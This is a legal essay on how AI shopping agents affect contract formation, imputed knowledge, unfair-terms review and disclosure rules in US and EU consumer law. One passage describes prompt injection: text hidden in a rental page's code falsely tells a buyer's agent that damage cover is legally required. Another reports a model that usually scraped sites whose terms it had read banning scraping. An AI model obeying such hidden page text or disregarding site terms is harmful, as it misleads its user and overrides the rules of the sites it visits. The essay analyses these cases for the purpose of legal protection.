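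It may also be unclear when the traveller accepted the terms. She might tell her agent in March to book a car if the price falls, approve a price in a chat in May, and never see the page where the agent ticks the box. In *Contracting By Agent*, Patel (2026) treats the first instruction, the approval in the chat, the agent's click and the payment as possible moments of acceptance, and notes that none automatically covers all the terms. The rental company, the booking site, the agent's maker and the payment provider may each have their own terms. Patel also thinks the traveller's absence from the checkout would strengthen a claim that the terms are unconscionable, though that claim arises only if there is a contract.

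### What the agent knew

The law sometimes treats a person who hires a human agent as knowing what the agent learned, a rule called imputed knowledge. DeMott (2003), in *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent’s Knowledge?*, gives the example of Isabella, an art collector who hires Bernard to buy land for a museum. Before the purchase, Bernard learns that Maisie has an unrecorded claim on the land, but he doesn't tell Isabella. The law treats Isabella as if she had known, so Maisie keeps her claim.

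The imputation rule applies when a fact matters both to the agent's duties and to the principal's legal position towards others, even if the agent never passed the fact on. DeMott argues that agents might keep quiet about things they think their principals would prefer not to know, and that imputation takes account of this. The American Law Institute, which publishes influential summaries of US law, highlights an opinion in which a federal appeals court called the general rule "axiomatic".

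The rule that imputes an agent's knowledge to its principal doesn't fit software neatly. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship between two persons who both consent to it. A textbook by Kleinberger (2011) states that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent. If software is only a tool, it has no knowledge to impute.

A seller could get part of the same result from UETA. Under section 15, an electronic message can count as received once it reaches a system that the recipient uses for such messages, even if no person knows it has arrived. Terms sent to an inbox that the traveller's agent manages could therefore count as received by her, although that would not mean she knew what they said.

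Imputation fits better if a company operates the agent for its users. Consumer Reports describes an arrangement in which that company, rather than the software, is the user's legal agent and may owe her a duty of care. The traveller could then have a claim against the company if it handled her booking carelessly. A court might also treat her as knowing whatever the company knew about the terms. It would first have to decide whether a company "knows" everything its software processes.

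If courts do impute to the traveller what her agent has read, she will find it hard to argue that a clause was hidden from her. Sellers who lie could also benefit, because imputation can create a defence to a claim of fraud, as DeMott notes. If a clerk falsely told the traveller that refuelling was free but her agent had read the refuelling clause, the company could argue that she already knew the truth through her agent.

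A court would also have to decide what counts as an agent reading a clause. In the scraping tests, GPT-5.2 opened the terms on most of the sites that banned scraping but usually scraped those sites anyway. A judge can ask a human agent what he understood, but a log showing that the text passed through a model is weak evidence that the agent identified the clause as important.

The case against the traveller is weaker if her agent could have read the clause but didn't. According to DeMott, the Restatement imputes facts that an agent "knows or has reason to know". An agent that saw a link marked "terms" had reason to know that there were terms, but not necessarily that they included a refuelling charge. Trans-Lex's *Attribution of knowledge to principal* (2020), a statement of principles for international business, goes further and includes facts that the agent "ought to have known". Under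 that wording, a principal whose agent skipped the contract might be treated as if the agent had read it.

If she owned an agent but booked the car herself, there is nothing to impute to her, because the agent took no part in the transaction. The company could only argue that she had an easy way to read the terms and ignored it. Arbel and Becher fear that judges will adopt this reasoning. Rida rejects it for European law, where the standard remains a human consumer and having an assistant doesn't make a person an expert.

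Legislatures can also provide that an agent's knowledge is not imputed to the client. Washington State has done this for clients of real estate brokers. Under *Imputed knowledge and notice* in the Revised Code of Washington, clients are not treated as knowing what only their agent knows, unless they agree otherwise in writing. A similar rule for AI agents would let consumers use them and still argue that a term surprised them.

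### Twelve thousand purchases in a weekend

An agent may accept a term that its principal never wanted. McCormack and Hoffman imagine such a case in *Agentic Commerce Needs Legal Infrastructure, and The Courts Are Coming*, which the American Arbitration Association's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* summarises. Bridget McCormack heads the association, a nonprofit that resolves commercial disputes for a fee.

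In one example, a company gives a purchasing agent broad authority, and over one weekend the agent makes 12,000 purchases from hundreds of suppliers. Because of a configuration error, it accepts an indemnity clause, which requires the company to cover certain losses the supplier suffers. On Monday the staff accept the goods and pay the invoices as usual, without knowing about the clause.

A court would probably first ask whether the agent had authority to accept the terms. Under the Restatement, human agents have actual authority if they reasonably believe that the principal wants them to act as they do, a test that is hard to apply to software. A supplier can more easily rely on apparent authority. It must show that it reasonably believed the agent had authority to accept the clause, and that it based this belief on the conduct of the company using the agent. Giving the agent a company account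 and paying for its earlier orders might be enough.

If the suppliers can't show that the agent had authority, they can argue that the company ratified the purchases, meaning it adopted them afterwards. A principal who knowingly accepts the benefit of an unauthorised deal is bound by all its terms, including any she never saw, so the company can't keep the goods and reject only the indemnity.

The company's obvious defence is that it accepted the goods without knowing about the clause. Hoffman thinks this could fail because of wilful blindness, the rule that deliberately avoiding a fact can count as knowing it. That seems right if the company switched off its agent's reports so that nobody would see them, but less convincing if it just didn't check the logs over a weekend. If courts also treated the agent's knowledge as the company's, the defence would almost never work, because the agent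 that exceeded its authority would always have "known" what it accepted. Once an employee discovers the clause, the company has to object quickly, because continuing to use the goods would look much more like a choice to accept it.

The traveller could ratify a mistake in the same way. Suppose she told her agent to decline all extras, but it leaves the $20-a-day damage cover ticked, and the company emails her a confirmation that lists the cover. If she can still remove the cover but collects the car without objecting, then on Stanford Law School's reasoning she has arguably adopted the whole booking. If her agent also handles her email, she might not see the confirmation before she collects the car.

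Agents also repeat mistakes at a scale people rarely reach. A purchasing clerk who misread an indemnity clause would probably accept it a few times before a colleague noticed. Consumer Finance Monitor, reporting on a podcast with McCormack and Hoffman, says the likely results of using agents include class actions over errors repeated across thousands or even millions of transactions.

### When the agent sends back different terms

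An agent might also try to change the contract. Suppose it replies to a seller's offer that it will buy a television at the listed price but will not accept arbitration, and the seller delivers the television without answering.

Section 14 of UETA leaves ordinary contract law to decide whose terms apply. Under the traditional common-law rule, a reply that changes the terms is a counter-offer, and a seller that goes ahead without objecting accepts it. Under US law on the sale of goods, if the two sides' documents don't amount to an agreement but both sides perform anyway, the contract consists of the terms on which the documents agree, with default rules filling the gaps. An arbitration clause that appears only in the seller's document would normally be excluded. The agent could therefore remove the clause under either rule.

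Proposing different terms works only if the agent hasn't already accepted the seller's. Most online checkouts won't process an order until the buyer ticks a box accepting the terms. If the agent ticks it and types "no arbitration" in the delivery notes, the company has a strong argument that the tick formed the contract and the note was just a request. Agents therefore have a better chance of changing terms by email, in a chat, or in direct negotiation with the seller's agent.

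If section 14 binds a traveller to terms that only her software reviewed, it should also be able to bind a seller whose software agreed to a change, even if no employee read her agent's message. The seller could better argue that its software, like a rental clerk, had no authority to change the contract. That argument is harder to maintain if the seller has deployed an agent to negotiate terms.

Proving what the two agents agreed to could be difficult. Hoffman lists the published terms, the changes the agents negotiated, both agents' logs and the platform's settings as possible evidence, and notes that there is no standard way to decide which of these is the contract. It may also be unclear whether an arbitration clause in the published terms covers a dispute about the changes.

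### The Legal Context Protocol

On June 24, 2026, the American Arbitration Association and the technology company Integra Ledger launched the Legal Context Protocol, a standard meant to provide that proof. *AAA® and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce*, a press release republished by Cejvan (2026), lists Google, IBM and the retailer Wayfair among the founding contributors. The developers started from the observation that agents have no standard place to look for a website's terms, which may be behind a link at the foot of the page or in a PDF several clicks away (Legal Context Protocol, *The Problem*, 2026).

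The draft specification, published as the Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard*, asks a company to put one small file at a fixed location on its website. The only thing the file must contain is a link to the terms, which have to be a separate document that an agent can download. A company can add more features, which the Legal Context Protocol's *Examples* arranges in levels:

- The basic file only shows where the terms are.
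- The next level adds a digital fingerprint of the document, a string of characters that changes if anyone alters the text.
- A company can also require the buyer's side to sign the terms digitally before the transaction.
- The fullest version adds details such as how to resolve disputes and return goods.

The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* describes a purchase in which the agent downloads the terms before paying and checks them against the fingerprint it was given. The payment record then includes the fingerprint, and each side keeps a copy of the terms. If they later disagree about which version applied, either side can calculate the fingerprint of its own copy and check whether it matches the one in the payment record.

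The protocol would solve a real problem, since companies change their terms and old versions disappear. But it wouldn't show whether the agent understood the terms or had authority to accept them. In the American Arbitration Association's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?*, McCormack acknowledges that the protocol doesn't deal with authority or with models' mistakes. The association also has a commercial interest in a standard that directs buyers to a named dispute service.

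One legal claim in the draft goes too far. Even at the basic level, the draft treats an agent that finds the terms and goes ahead with the purchase as affirmatively consenting to them, and cites section 14 of UETA in support. Section 14 allows agents to form contracts, but it doesn't make finding a document the same as accepting it. If courts adopted the draft's view, terms linked from a file that no human customer would open could bind everyone who shops through an agent.

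The protocol could also make imputed knowledge easier to prove. If the traveller's agent had checked the fingerprint before paying, the rental company could show which arbitration clause the agent had downloaded, even if the agent never mentioned it to her.

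## Whether courts would still police unfair terms that an agent had read

Even if her agent's click binds the traveller to the contract, she can still ask a court not to enforce a particular term. Most of the doctrines she would use developed around customers who had not read what they signed. If her agent read the arbitration clause and ticked the box anyway, the rental company will argue that she no longer needs protecting. That argument is stronger against doctrines that protect her from surprise than against those that protect her from having no choice or from harsh terms.

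### Unconscionability

Courts normally find a harsh term unconscionable only if there was also a fault in how the customer came to accept it, which lawyers call procedural unconscionability. To establish that fault, courts usually look for unfair surprise or a lack of meaningful choice, according to Bar-Gill, Ben-Shahar and Marotta-Wurgler (2025), in *A Companion Guide to the Restatement of Consumer Contracts*. The three were the Restatement's Reporters, or main drafters. The American Law Institute published the Restatement, a summary of US case law, in 2024.

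An agent can remove most of the surprise, but it may not give the customer any more choice. In *OTO v. Kho* (2019), the California Supreme Court refused to enforce an arbitration agreement against Ken Kho, a technician at a car dealership. A porter had brought the papers to his workstation and waited while he signed. The text was tiny and dense, and Kho's first language was Chinese. An agent on his phone could have explained the agreement in Chinese within seconds, but the porter would still have been waiting and Kho would still have needed his job.

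California courts use a sliding scale to decide whether to strike out a term. The more unfair the process of making the contract was, the less harsh the term has to be, and the fairer the process, the harsher the term has to be. *Sliding Scales of Justice?*, an article in the California Law Review, defends this approach as a flexible way to deal with form contracts and with unequal relationships such as employment. Under this approach, a term would be harder to strike out if an agent had read it, but a harsh enough term could still fail.

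US customers don't have much of this protection to lose. Most courts enforce a company's standard terms unless they find them shockingly unfair, as Boyack (2026) writes in *Modern Consumer Contracting and Online Terms*.

### The Reporters' market test

Bar-Gill and colleagues want courts to ask whether a term affects the decisions of a substantial number of consumers. If it does, they expect competition to constrain it and see less need for a court to step in. A gym member who picks a cheaper deal with a termination fee typically understands the trade, but hardly anyone thinks about the arbitration clause. The Reporters believe that most standard terms are like the arbitration clause, and the Restatement presumes that standard terms are procedurally unconscionable.

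Under this test, what one customer's agent read matters little. McCoy (2025), in *Inflection Points in the Drafting of the Restatement of Consumer Contracts*, quotes a 2013 memorandum in which the Reporters distinguished their test from an inquiry into what the individual consumer knew. The court would look at how many purchases agents changed because of the term. If every company at the airport requires arbitration and agents accept it because they have no alternative, the clause still affects almost nobody's decision, and the presumption stands. Courts could therefore continue to police a take-it-or-leave-it term that every customer's agent had read.

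A company can rebut the presumption with survey evidence. Agents' logs might be better evidence, since they could record how many agents abandoned a booking after reading a clause. If 5% did, the informed-minority formula shows that this could be enough to make a company offer a clause that costs it little, but not an expensive one. A court that treated 5% as a "substantial number" for every clause would therefore sometimes assume that competition was working when it wasn't.

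A seller that offered its fair contract only to people who use agents could also cite their choices as proof that the market was competitive. But a 2015 draft of the Restatement told courts to look at consumers in the relevant segment if the market is segmented, so the choices of agent users would not excuse the contract offered to other people.

The Reporters' early drafts would have prevented courts from finding a term unconscionable if it affected enough decisions. McCoy, who advised on the project, writes that opponents, including state attorneys general and consumer groups, objected that courts would need the kind of market analysis used in antitrust cases, which few consumers can afford, and that competition might take years to correct a bad term. The final text lets courts review every term for unconscionability.

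In their notes, which are not an official part of the Restatement, the Reporters keep some of the original idea. They advise courts to leave even "egregiously high" prices alone where customers notice them, unless there are special circumstances or a statute bans the price. If agents pointed out the $10-a-gallon refuelling charge to enough renters, a court that followed the notes might stop reviewing it. That would be reasonable for renters who had been warned and could easily avoid the charge, but not for those who had no agent.

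Bar-Gill and colleagues already see a similar danger in clear notices. The more a company discloses, the harder it is for customers to show a procedural fault, even though hardly anyone reads the disclosures. An agent that reads the terms but tells its user nothing could have the same effect.

### Terms the customer would have refused

Another US doctrine protects a customer's reasonable expectations. Under section 211(3) of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, the American Law Institute's older summary of general contract law, a standard term is not part of the contract if the company has reason to believe that the customer would not have agreed if she had known about it.

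This rule already depends on how a customer who knows about the term would respond, so agents don't undermine its logic, but they do change the evidence. If the traveller's agent read the clause and accepted it, the company has less reason to believe that she would have refused. But suppose 40% of agents abandon the booking when they find a clause that lets the company charge for damage weeks after the car's return. The company then knows that many people who understand the clause reject it, and a customer without an agent can use that knowledge as evidence against the company. Agents that refuse bad terms could therefore help people who never read them, even if the company doesn't change its contract.

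According to Hoffman (2025), in *Consumers' Unreasonable Textual Expectations*, the older rule came largely from insurance law, and courts hardly used it until recently. Section 4 of the Restatement of Consumer Contracts is an attempt to revive it. Under that section, courts should interpret standard terms to give effect to the consumer's reasonable expectations, and the comments allow a court to refuse to enforce a conflicting term even when its meaning is clear.

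What counts as reasonable depends on all the circumstances, including how consumers ordinarily behave and how this consumer dealt with the business. A company could argue that booking through an agent was one of those circumstances. The customer could answer that most people who use an agent still don't know what is in the contract.

Under a test based on what people actually expect, harsh terms could also become safe simply by becoming well known, and agents could make this weakness worse. If every agent tells its user that car rental companies require arbitration, people will come to expect it, and the clause will no longer conflict with their expectations. Dagan, Gergen and Heller (2026), in *Liberal Consumer Contract Law*, want courts to ask instead what consumers are entitled to expect. Under that test, the traveller would keep her protection however often her agent had warned her.

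*Abuse of Contract* (Cherry, 2026) describes online terms that purport to cover the family of the customer who opened the account. An agent that reads such a term for the customer does not help relatives who had no one read it for them. The paper proposes a new legal claim against terms that go far beyond what reasonable consumers expect.

### Ambiguous wording

When a standard term has more than one reasonable meaning, courts prefer the one less favorable to the business that supplied it. The usual reason is that the business chose the words and could have made them clearer. That is still true when an agent reads them, so the rule should largely survive. It would become more useful if sellers began looking for wording that agents misread.

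AI might still reduce the number of terms that courts consider ambiguous. For *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), Arbel and Hoffman hid a negotiated term in real contracts and asked language models and experienced lawyers to predict it from the rest of the document. The models were right 88% of the time and the lawyers 59%. A company could offer a model's prediction as evidence that a vague clause has one likely meaning. But the models were nearly perfect only when the hidden term was commercially normal. They were right about 60% of the time when it was unusual, and a surprising term in the fine print is more like those cases.

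### Fairness review in Europe

European law relies much less on surprise. Under the EU's 1993 directive on unfair terms in consumer contracts (Directive 93/13), a term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the parties' rights and obligations to the consumer's detriment. An unfair term does not bind the consumer, but the rest of the contract stays in force if it can work without that term. Consumer organisations can also go to court to stop a company from using an unfair term, without having to find a customer who overlooked it.

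The EU's Court of Justice has held that a consumer's own expertise does not remove this protection. In *Costea* (2015), a Romanian lawyer had taken out a bank loan unconnected with his profession. The court treated him as a consumer, reasoning that even someone with a high level of technical knowledge can be in a weak position against a business that drafts the terms in advance. If a lawyer who can read the contract keeps this protection, a traveller whose software can read it should keep it too.

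The directive's fairness test, though, covers only terms that the parties have not individually negotiated. It also generally excludes the main subject of the contract and whether the price is fair value, as long as the company has put those terms in plain, intelligible language.

The traveller can't ask a court to decide that $40 a day is too much for a small car. It is less clear whether a court can review additional charges. In 2009, the UK Supreme Court held that the overdraft charges that Armstrong and Vickers later analysed were part of the price customers paid for their accounts, so courts could not assess whether the charges were too high for what customers received.

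Agents could weaken European consumer protection by changing how courts apply the plain-language requirement. The Court of Justice judges clarity from the viewpoint of an average consumer who is reasonably well informed and observant. If national courts began to assume that this consumer had an agent, they could call a convoluted pricing formula intelligible because software can work it out instantly. More prices would then escape review for unfairness. Courts would avoid this if they followed Rida's view that the standard remains a human consumer.

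### A seven-day clause instead of fourteen days

Agents are more likely to affect the exemption for negotiated terms, because they make negotiating easy. Suppose the traveller rents a car in Spain, and the contract lets the company charge her for damage it finds up to 14 days after she returns the car, based on its own inspection. Her agent objects, and the company's system agrees to seven days.

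The rest of the contract stays open to review, because the directive expressly provides that negotiating one term, or some aspects of it, does not exempt the remainder of what is still a standard contract. A court could still review the arbitration clause. It could probably also review the part of the damage clause that makes the company's inspection decisive, since the agent changed only the number of days.

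The seven-day limit itself is harder to classify. The company has to prove that the parties negotiated it, and the directive treats a term as not negotiated if the company drafted it in advance and the consumer could not influence its substance. If the system offers seven days to everyone who objects, the company drafted both versions and the agent only chose between them. If the agent proposed its own wording and the company changed its position in response, the company has a much better case.

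A successful negotiation could leave the traveller worse off. If a court found the 14-day clause unfair, it would have to strike out the whole clause, because the Court of Justice doesn't allow national courts to shorten an unfair clause to a reasonable length. The company would then have to prove under ordinary law that she caused the damage. But if the seven-day limit counts as negotiated, a court can't strike it out for being too long. A €600 bill for a scratch found on day five would then be harder to contest than if the agent had never asked for a change.

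In *Ibercaja Banco* (2020), a Spanish mortgage case, a bank had lowered the minimum interest rate on a loan from 3.25% to 2.35% while borrowers were challenging such minimums as unfair. The borrower added a handwritten statement that he understood the new minimum. The Court of Justice held that the statement did not by itself prove that the term had been individually negotiated, and left the Spanish court to decide whether he had been able to influence it. By the same reasoning, a log showing that an agent read and understood a clause would not prove that anyone negotiated it.

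A company could try to protect doubtful clauses by giving every agent a small concession. *A Negotiated Instrument* by Lewis (2022) proposes that US law should require electronic contract forms to allow at least minimal negotiation. In Europe, a rule like that could help companies argue that a clause was negotiated and is therefore exempt from review for unfairness. An agent that knows the law might do better to accept a clause that is probably void than to bargain for a milder one.

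In the United States, a court can still find a negotiated term unconscionable, but the negotiation suggests that the customer had a choice. The company might argue that an agent able to change the damage clause could also have asked about arbitration. But if the agent did ask and the company refused, the agent's log would be good evidence that the traveller had no meaningful choice. She could also lose the benefit of the rule that ambiguous terms are read against the party that drafted them if her agent wrote the unclear words, such as "seven days" without specifying calendar or working days.

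### "She could have used an agent"

The broadest argument for relaxing courts' review of unfair terms is that if anyone can have a contract explained for free, a person who accepts a bad term is solely to blame. This argument would apply even to customers whose agents read nothing.

US courts have used similar reasoning about human helpers. *The Duty to Make Contracts Understandable* (Blasie, 2024) cites a leading treatise for the rule that someone who chose not to consult a lawyer cannot later complain of misunderstanding the contract. It also cites *Arce v. U-Pull-It Auto Parts* (2008), in which a man could not read the release he signed at a junkyard. The court said he could have asked another man, who read both English and Spanish, to translate it, or asked for a Spanish-speaking employee. An agent costs less than a lawyer and is easier to find than a translator, so a court could easily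 extend this reasoning to people who could have used one.

But the cases concern whether the customer agreed to the contract at all. A court applying unconscionability doctrine assumes that she did and decides whether to enforce the term anyway. Even on agreement, Knapp (2015), in *Is There a "Duty to Read"?*, thinks the duty to read would be better called a presumption of knowing assent. A presumption can be rebutted by contrary evidence, such as proof that the agent never told its user about the clause.

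Arbel and Becher anticipated this argument in 2022 and think it is too early to accept it. In their essay for The Regulatory Review, they write that smart readers do not justify completely abandoning existing legal safeguards. Their position leaves open what should happen once the technology is good and nearly everyone has it.

The most obvious problem today is that few people have access to an agent. Even Muse's users are only a small fraction of the population. If a court asked what a customer with an agent would have noticed, everyone without one would lose protection. People whose cheap agents read carelessly could also lose out.

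Wider access would not prevent mistakes, such as signing a harmful agreement without reviewing it. Human readers tend to make different mistakes from one another, whereas everyone who uses the same model may get the same clause wrong. If courts stopped reviewing terms that an agent had read, a seller would gain more from finding wording that a popular model misreads. The customer could try to recover her loss from the agent's maker, but a summary on Arbel's website of his article with Becher describes her remedies against the maker as limited.

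Finally, if all sellers use the same term, customers have no alternative, even if each has a perfect agent. If the law relaxed review just because an agent had read the term, customers would still have to accept it, even though they knew exactly what they were giving up. The argument for relaxing review is much stronger when the agent makes a real trade. If the company offers two prices and the traveller's agent, on her instructions, accepts arbitration in return for $5 off, a court has a good reason to hold her to it.

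### Rules that do not depend on reading

Two recent articles would make it less important who read the terms, though they disagree about consent. In *Form Contract Consent and the Doctrinal Ordinariness of Limited Awareness*, Barnes (2026) defends the rule that binds people to terms they haven't read. He points out that contract law often enforces agreements between people who know only part of what they agreed to. For example, someone who knows she lacks information but goes ahead anyway usually bears the risk, and a buyer can be bound by terms that arrive after she has paid.

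Barnes concludes that the real issue is whether particular terms should be enforceable, not whether customers consented to them, and he wants legislatures to regulate the bad ones directly. If consent never required knowledge, an agent's knowledge doesn't make the consent any more valid. A statutory ban would also protect customers equally, whether or not they use agents. But US states have little power to ban arbitration clauses, because federal law protects them. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the US Supreme Court upheld an arbitration clause that barred class actions, so the traveller would probably need Congress to act.

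Dagan and colleagues would give judges a larger role. They see buying a coffee or taking out a mortgage as an errand that consumer law should let people finish without thinking about the contract. They would replace the opportunity-to-read rule with an expanded version of the sales-law rule for conflicting documents, which keeps only the terms both sides agreed to. An arbitration clause would presumably not become part of the rental contract just because the company had posted it where an agent could find it.

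This would spare people from needing an agent to buy safely, but judges would have to decide what a fair contract contains. They could get it wrong, and some customers would rather accept a harsh term for a lower price. Agents might help by giving courts better evidence of which terms people accept when they understand them and have an alternative.

### When the seller supplies the agent

In *Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy*, Pasquale and Carter (2025) respond to Kar and Yu's proposal that courts be stricter about consent. Kar and Yu want courts to separate the parts of an online privacy policy that add real contract terms from mere boilerplate. Companies would then have to ask for personal data in short, clear requests. Pasquale and Carter doubt that anyone would read even those, and expect people to let agents answer them.

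Pasquale and Carter don't expect agents to negotiate much over privacy terms, because companies write them to satisfy regulators and courts rather than individual customers. An agent would mostly decline new terms. For that to help, the law might have to stop companies from cutting off existing customers who refuse. They suggest building on a California privacy law that forbids retaliation against people who use their rights.

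Pasquale and Carter mainly fear that companies that profit from data would supply the agents. Such companies could jointly promote lenient agents in app stores and crowd out stricter ones offered by consumer groups. A lenient agent might play down the risks of a term, or collect data itself on the pretext of needing it to explain the terms. Whoever designed the most popular agents would then in effect set data-protection policy for millions of people. Pasquale and Carter present this as a scenario rather than a finding, but they compare it to the way search engines have blurred the line between paid and unpaid results.

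If courts treated an agent's acceptance as informed consent, a company could write the terms, supply the agent that accepts them, and rely on that acceptance to avoid review. Pasquale and Carter suggest licensing agents, giving them a legal duty to serve their users' interests, or having governments provide or subsidise them.

An honest agent could still make choices that are sensible for one person but bad for consumers as a group. A bank might offer customers a small discount for permission to track what they do in other apps. Each customer's data is worth little, so each agent might accept, but the combined data could be worth far more than all the discounts. Pasquale and Carter propose paying people about two-thirds of the value of their data, but concede that this value is hard to determine. Courts that review one contract at a time are poorly placed to address this, however well the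 agent has read the terms.

### Law reform

The first judges to face these arguments will probably start from the older cases about lawyers and translators, but law reformers have begun to write rules for consumers' agents. The European Law Institute, an independent body that drafts proposals for European law, adopted a set in April 2025 (*ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants*, 2025). One of these rules, which Pasquale and Carter cite, would require an agent's supplier to disclose conflicts of interest. A follow-up project with UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, is due to produce model contract terms by March 2027.

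European and British authorities are also revising consumer law more generally. *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, expected the European Commission to propose a Digital Fairness Act in the last quarter of 2026. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority is rewriting its guidance on unfair terms, and its consultation closed in March, according to Harbottle & Lewis' *Unfair contract terms in consumer contracts*.

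The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 applies the fairness test to negotiated terms as well as standard ones, so consumers there don't lose its protection when an agent negotiates for them. A British traveller whose agent got the damage period down to seven days could still ask a court to strike out the term.

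## Consumer protection law that relies on disclosure to human readers

A court can strike out an unfair term that nobody read, but much of consumer law tries to protect buyers earlier, by requiring sellers to disclose certain facts and banning misleading statements. CERRE's *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, a July 2026 paper by the German law professor Christoph Busch, points out that EU consumer law assumes a human decides what to buy. If an agent reads the page instead, it is unclear whom the seller must inform and whom it must not mislead.

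### Whom a page has to mislead

US courts decide whether marketing is deceptive by asking whether it would mislead a hypothetical reasonable consumer, as Bloomberg Law's *AI, E-Commerce Test Limits of the Reasonable Consumer Standard* (2026) explains. Under the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, a practice is misleading if it is likely to deceive the average consumer and lead her to a decision she would not otherwise have made.

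Suppose the rental company's page tells human visitors that damage cover is optional, but text hidden in the page's code says that local law requires it. Planting text to change what an AI system does is called prompt injection. If the traveller's agent passes the claim on and she approves the cover, the company has deceived her through the agent. Existing law should treat this much like a lie told to a friend who was booking for her.

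The law is harder to apply when an executing agent pays for the cover without telling the traveller, because no person believed the false statement. CERRE's paper warns that EU law protects consumers from dark patterns but gives no equivalent protection to their agents. The traveller's best argument is probably that if the agent's click counts as hers when the company enforces the contract, a trick that produced the click should count as a trick on her.

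In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act against unfair practices, even if they deceive no one. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. Hidden instructions to AI agents fit this definition well. But a seller that uses ordinary fine print might argue that customers could easily have avoided the harm by having a free AI agent read the terms.

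Malloch and Rust (2026) report in *Custobots and consumer law* that the UK's Competition and Markets Authority starts from the view that consumer law applies whether a person makes a decision or leaves it to a bot. They ask whether a test based on the average consumer will still be suitable. They also suggest that agents could make their users anonymous, so a seller might not know it was dealing with a vulnerable customer. Rules that depend on the seller's knowledge would then be harder to enforce.

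On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act to replace the 2005 directive. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes the proposal's ban on online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise "materially distort the economic behaviour of consumers". The quoted wording could cover a page that tricks only the agent, since the traveller still spends $80 on something she didn't want. The courts would have to confirm that reading.

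Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal also clarifies that continuing to use a service counts as a decision the law protects. This would help the traveller if the rental company misled her about new account terms that she accepts by continuing to use her account. It might also help her if the company misled her agent instead.

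A page can also mislead people without misleading agents. A company might advertise free refuelling in large letters and withdraw the offer in a footnote that any agent would read. If courts judged the page by whether it would mislead a buyer who uses an agent, the company could lawfully mislead buyers without one. Courts could avoid this by still judging the page by its effect on human readers and asking separately whether it misled an agent.

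The second question might even be easier to answer. Courts often need consumer surveys to find out how people understand an advertisement. Either side could test a page on an agent by having the agent visit it a thousand times and counting how often it bought the cover. But the test would have to use the version that made the purchase, which the agent's maker might have replaced before the trial.

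### Disclosures written for agents

In *Consumer Law for AI Agents*, Busch (2025) began to consider what consumer law would look like if it worked for both humans and machines. *AI Agents as Enablers of Personalized Law*, also by Busch, describes two ways disclosure rules could change.

Lawmakers could require less disclosure when a buyer uses an agent, because the agent can collect information from reviews and comparison sites. Busch thinks this would shift too much risk to consumers, who would depend on agents whose quality they can't easily judge.

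Busch prefers to require more detail, in a structured form meant for software. Extra detail overwhelms human readers, but an agent can pick out what matters to its user. For example, the law could require a car rental company to publish the share of rentals that end in a damage charge and the size of the typical charge, neither of which is in the contract. Few travellers would look up these figures, but an agent could use them to judge whether damage cover was worth $20 a day.

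The EU's Digital Services Act already requires online services such as social networks to publish their terms in a machine-readable format. Between 2026 and 2030, various products will also need a digital passport under EU law, with data on materials and repairs.

Consent to pay is harder to adapt. EU law requires an online buyer to acknowledge explicitly that her order obliges her to pay, usually by pressing a clearly labelled button. If the seller doesn't arrange this, the order does not bind her. Whether an agent can give the acknowledgement for her is unresolved, and when an agent orders through a direct connection to the seller's system, there is no screen to show a button on. On a strict reading, customers could treat such orders as not binding, so sellers also have a reason to want a clear rule.

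CERRE's paper proposes "compliance by protocol", which means building information duties, consent and redress into the technical standards that agents use to buy things. The seller's system could then block a sale until it had sent the required facts and received valid consent.

The Digital Fairness Act would ease information duties when both sides use automated systems, according to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an article by the law firm William Fry. This sounds closer to the approach Busch rejects, though its effect depends on which duties remain. Detailed data would be easiest to send and use in a sale between two automated systems.

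### One cancellation right in two forms

EU consumers can generally withdraw from a contract made online within 14 days. The traveller's booking is an exception, because the right does not cover car rentals for specific dates. But suppose that on March 3 she also joins the rental company's roadside-assistance club, which costs €9 a month, and asks for the service to start at once. The company could explain her rights in words for her and in data for her agent (the wording and figures are invented):

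| Point | Notice for a person | Data for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | You can withdraw within 14 days | Last day: March 17 |
| Reason | You need not give a reason | Reason required: no |
| Cost | You pay for the days you have used | €0.29 per day from March 3 |
| Method | Press the withdrawal button in your account | Web address that accepts a withdrawal and returns a receipt |
| Who can act | Not mentioned | Customer or authorised agent |
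| Later cancellation | One month's notice | Notice: one month; next charge: April 3 |

The traveller can use the notice only if she remembers when she joined and counts the days. Her agent can record the deadline, see on March 16 that she hasn't needed the service, and ask whether she wants to keep it. If she says no, the agent withdraws, saves the receipt, and checks that the company charges her no more than about €4 for the 14 days.

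The two versions may conflict. If the data gave March 10 as the last day, the agent might give up a week too early. A sensible rule would bind the company to whichever version is better for the customer, since the company controls both. Regulators could also check such data on thousands of websites automatically.

An accurate disclosure can still describe a bad procedure. If the disclosed cancellation method were "by telephone, weekday mornings only", the agent would know how to cancel but might be unable to do it. In Huang and Xiao's simulation, requiring a telephone call usually stopped even renters with agents from cancelling in time.

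The EU therefore requires a withdrawal button as well as a notice. Member states had to write this into national law by December 19, 2025, according to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*. An AI agent that works through a browser can press the button even if the site provides no special data for agents.

### Should consumers need technology to protect themselves?

Lauren Willis, a professor at Loyola Law School, objects to making consumers acquire technology to fight the technology businesses use. "If it's a tech war, the businesses are going to win," she told Bloomberg Law. She would rather make websites follow a code, as buildings do, with standard features such as a recognisable cancellation button.

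In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) makes the related complaint that the proposed Digital Fairness Act leaves too much of the work to users. She advises the campaign group European Digital Rights.

In tests by Li and colleagues, page layouts designed to steer shopping agents led them to make poor purchases, which gives Willis some support. Newer models did much better, but a seller can keep changing its layout until the agents fail again. Sellers also gain each time a trick works, while a consumer who buys a better agent protects only herself.

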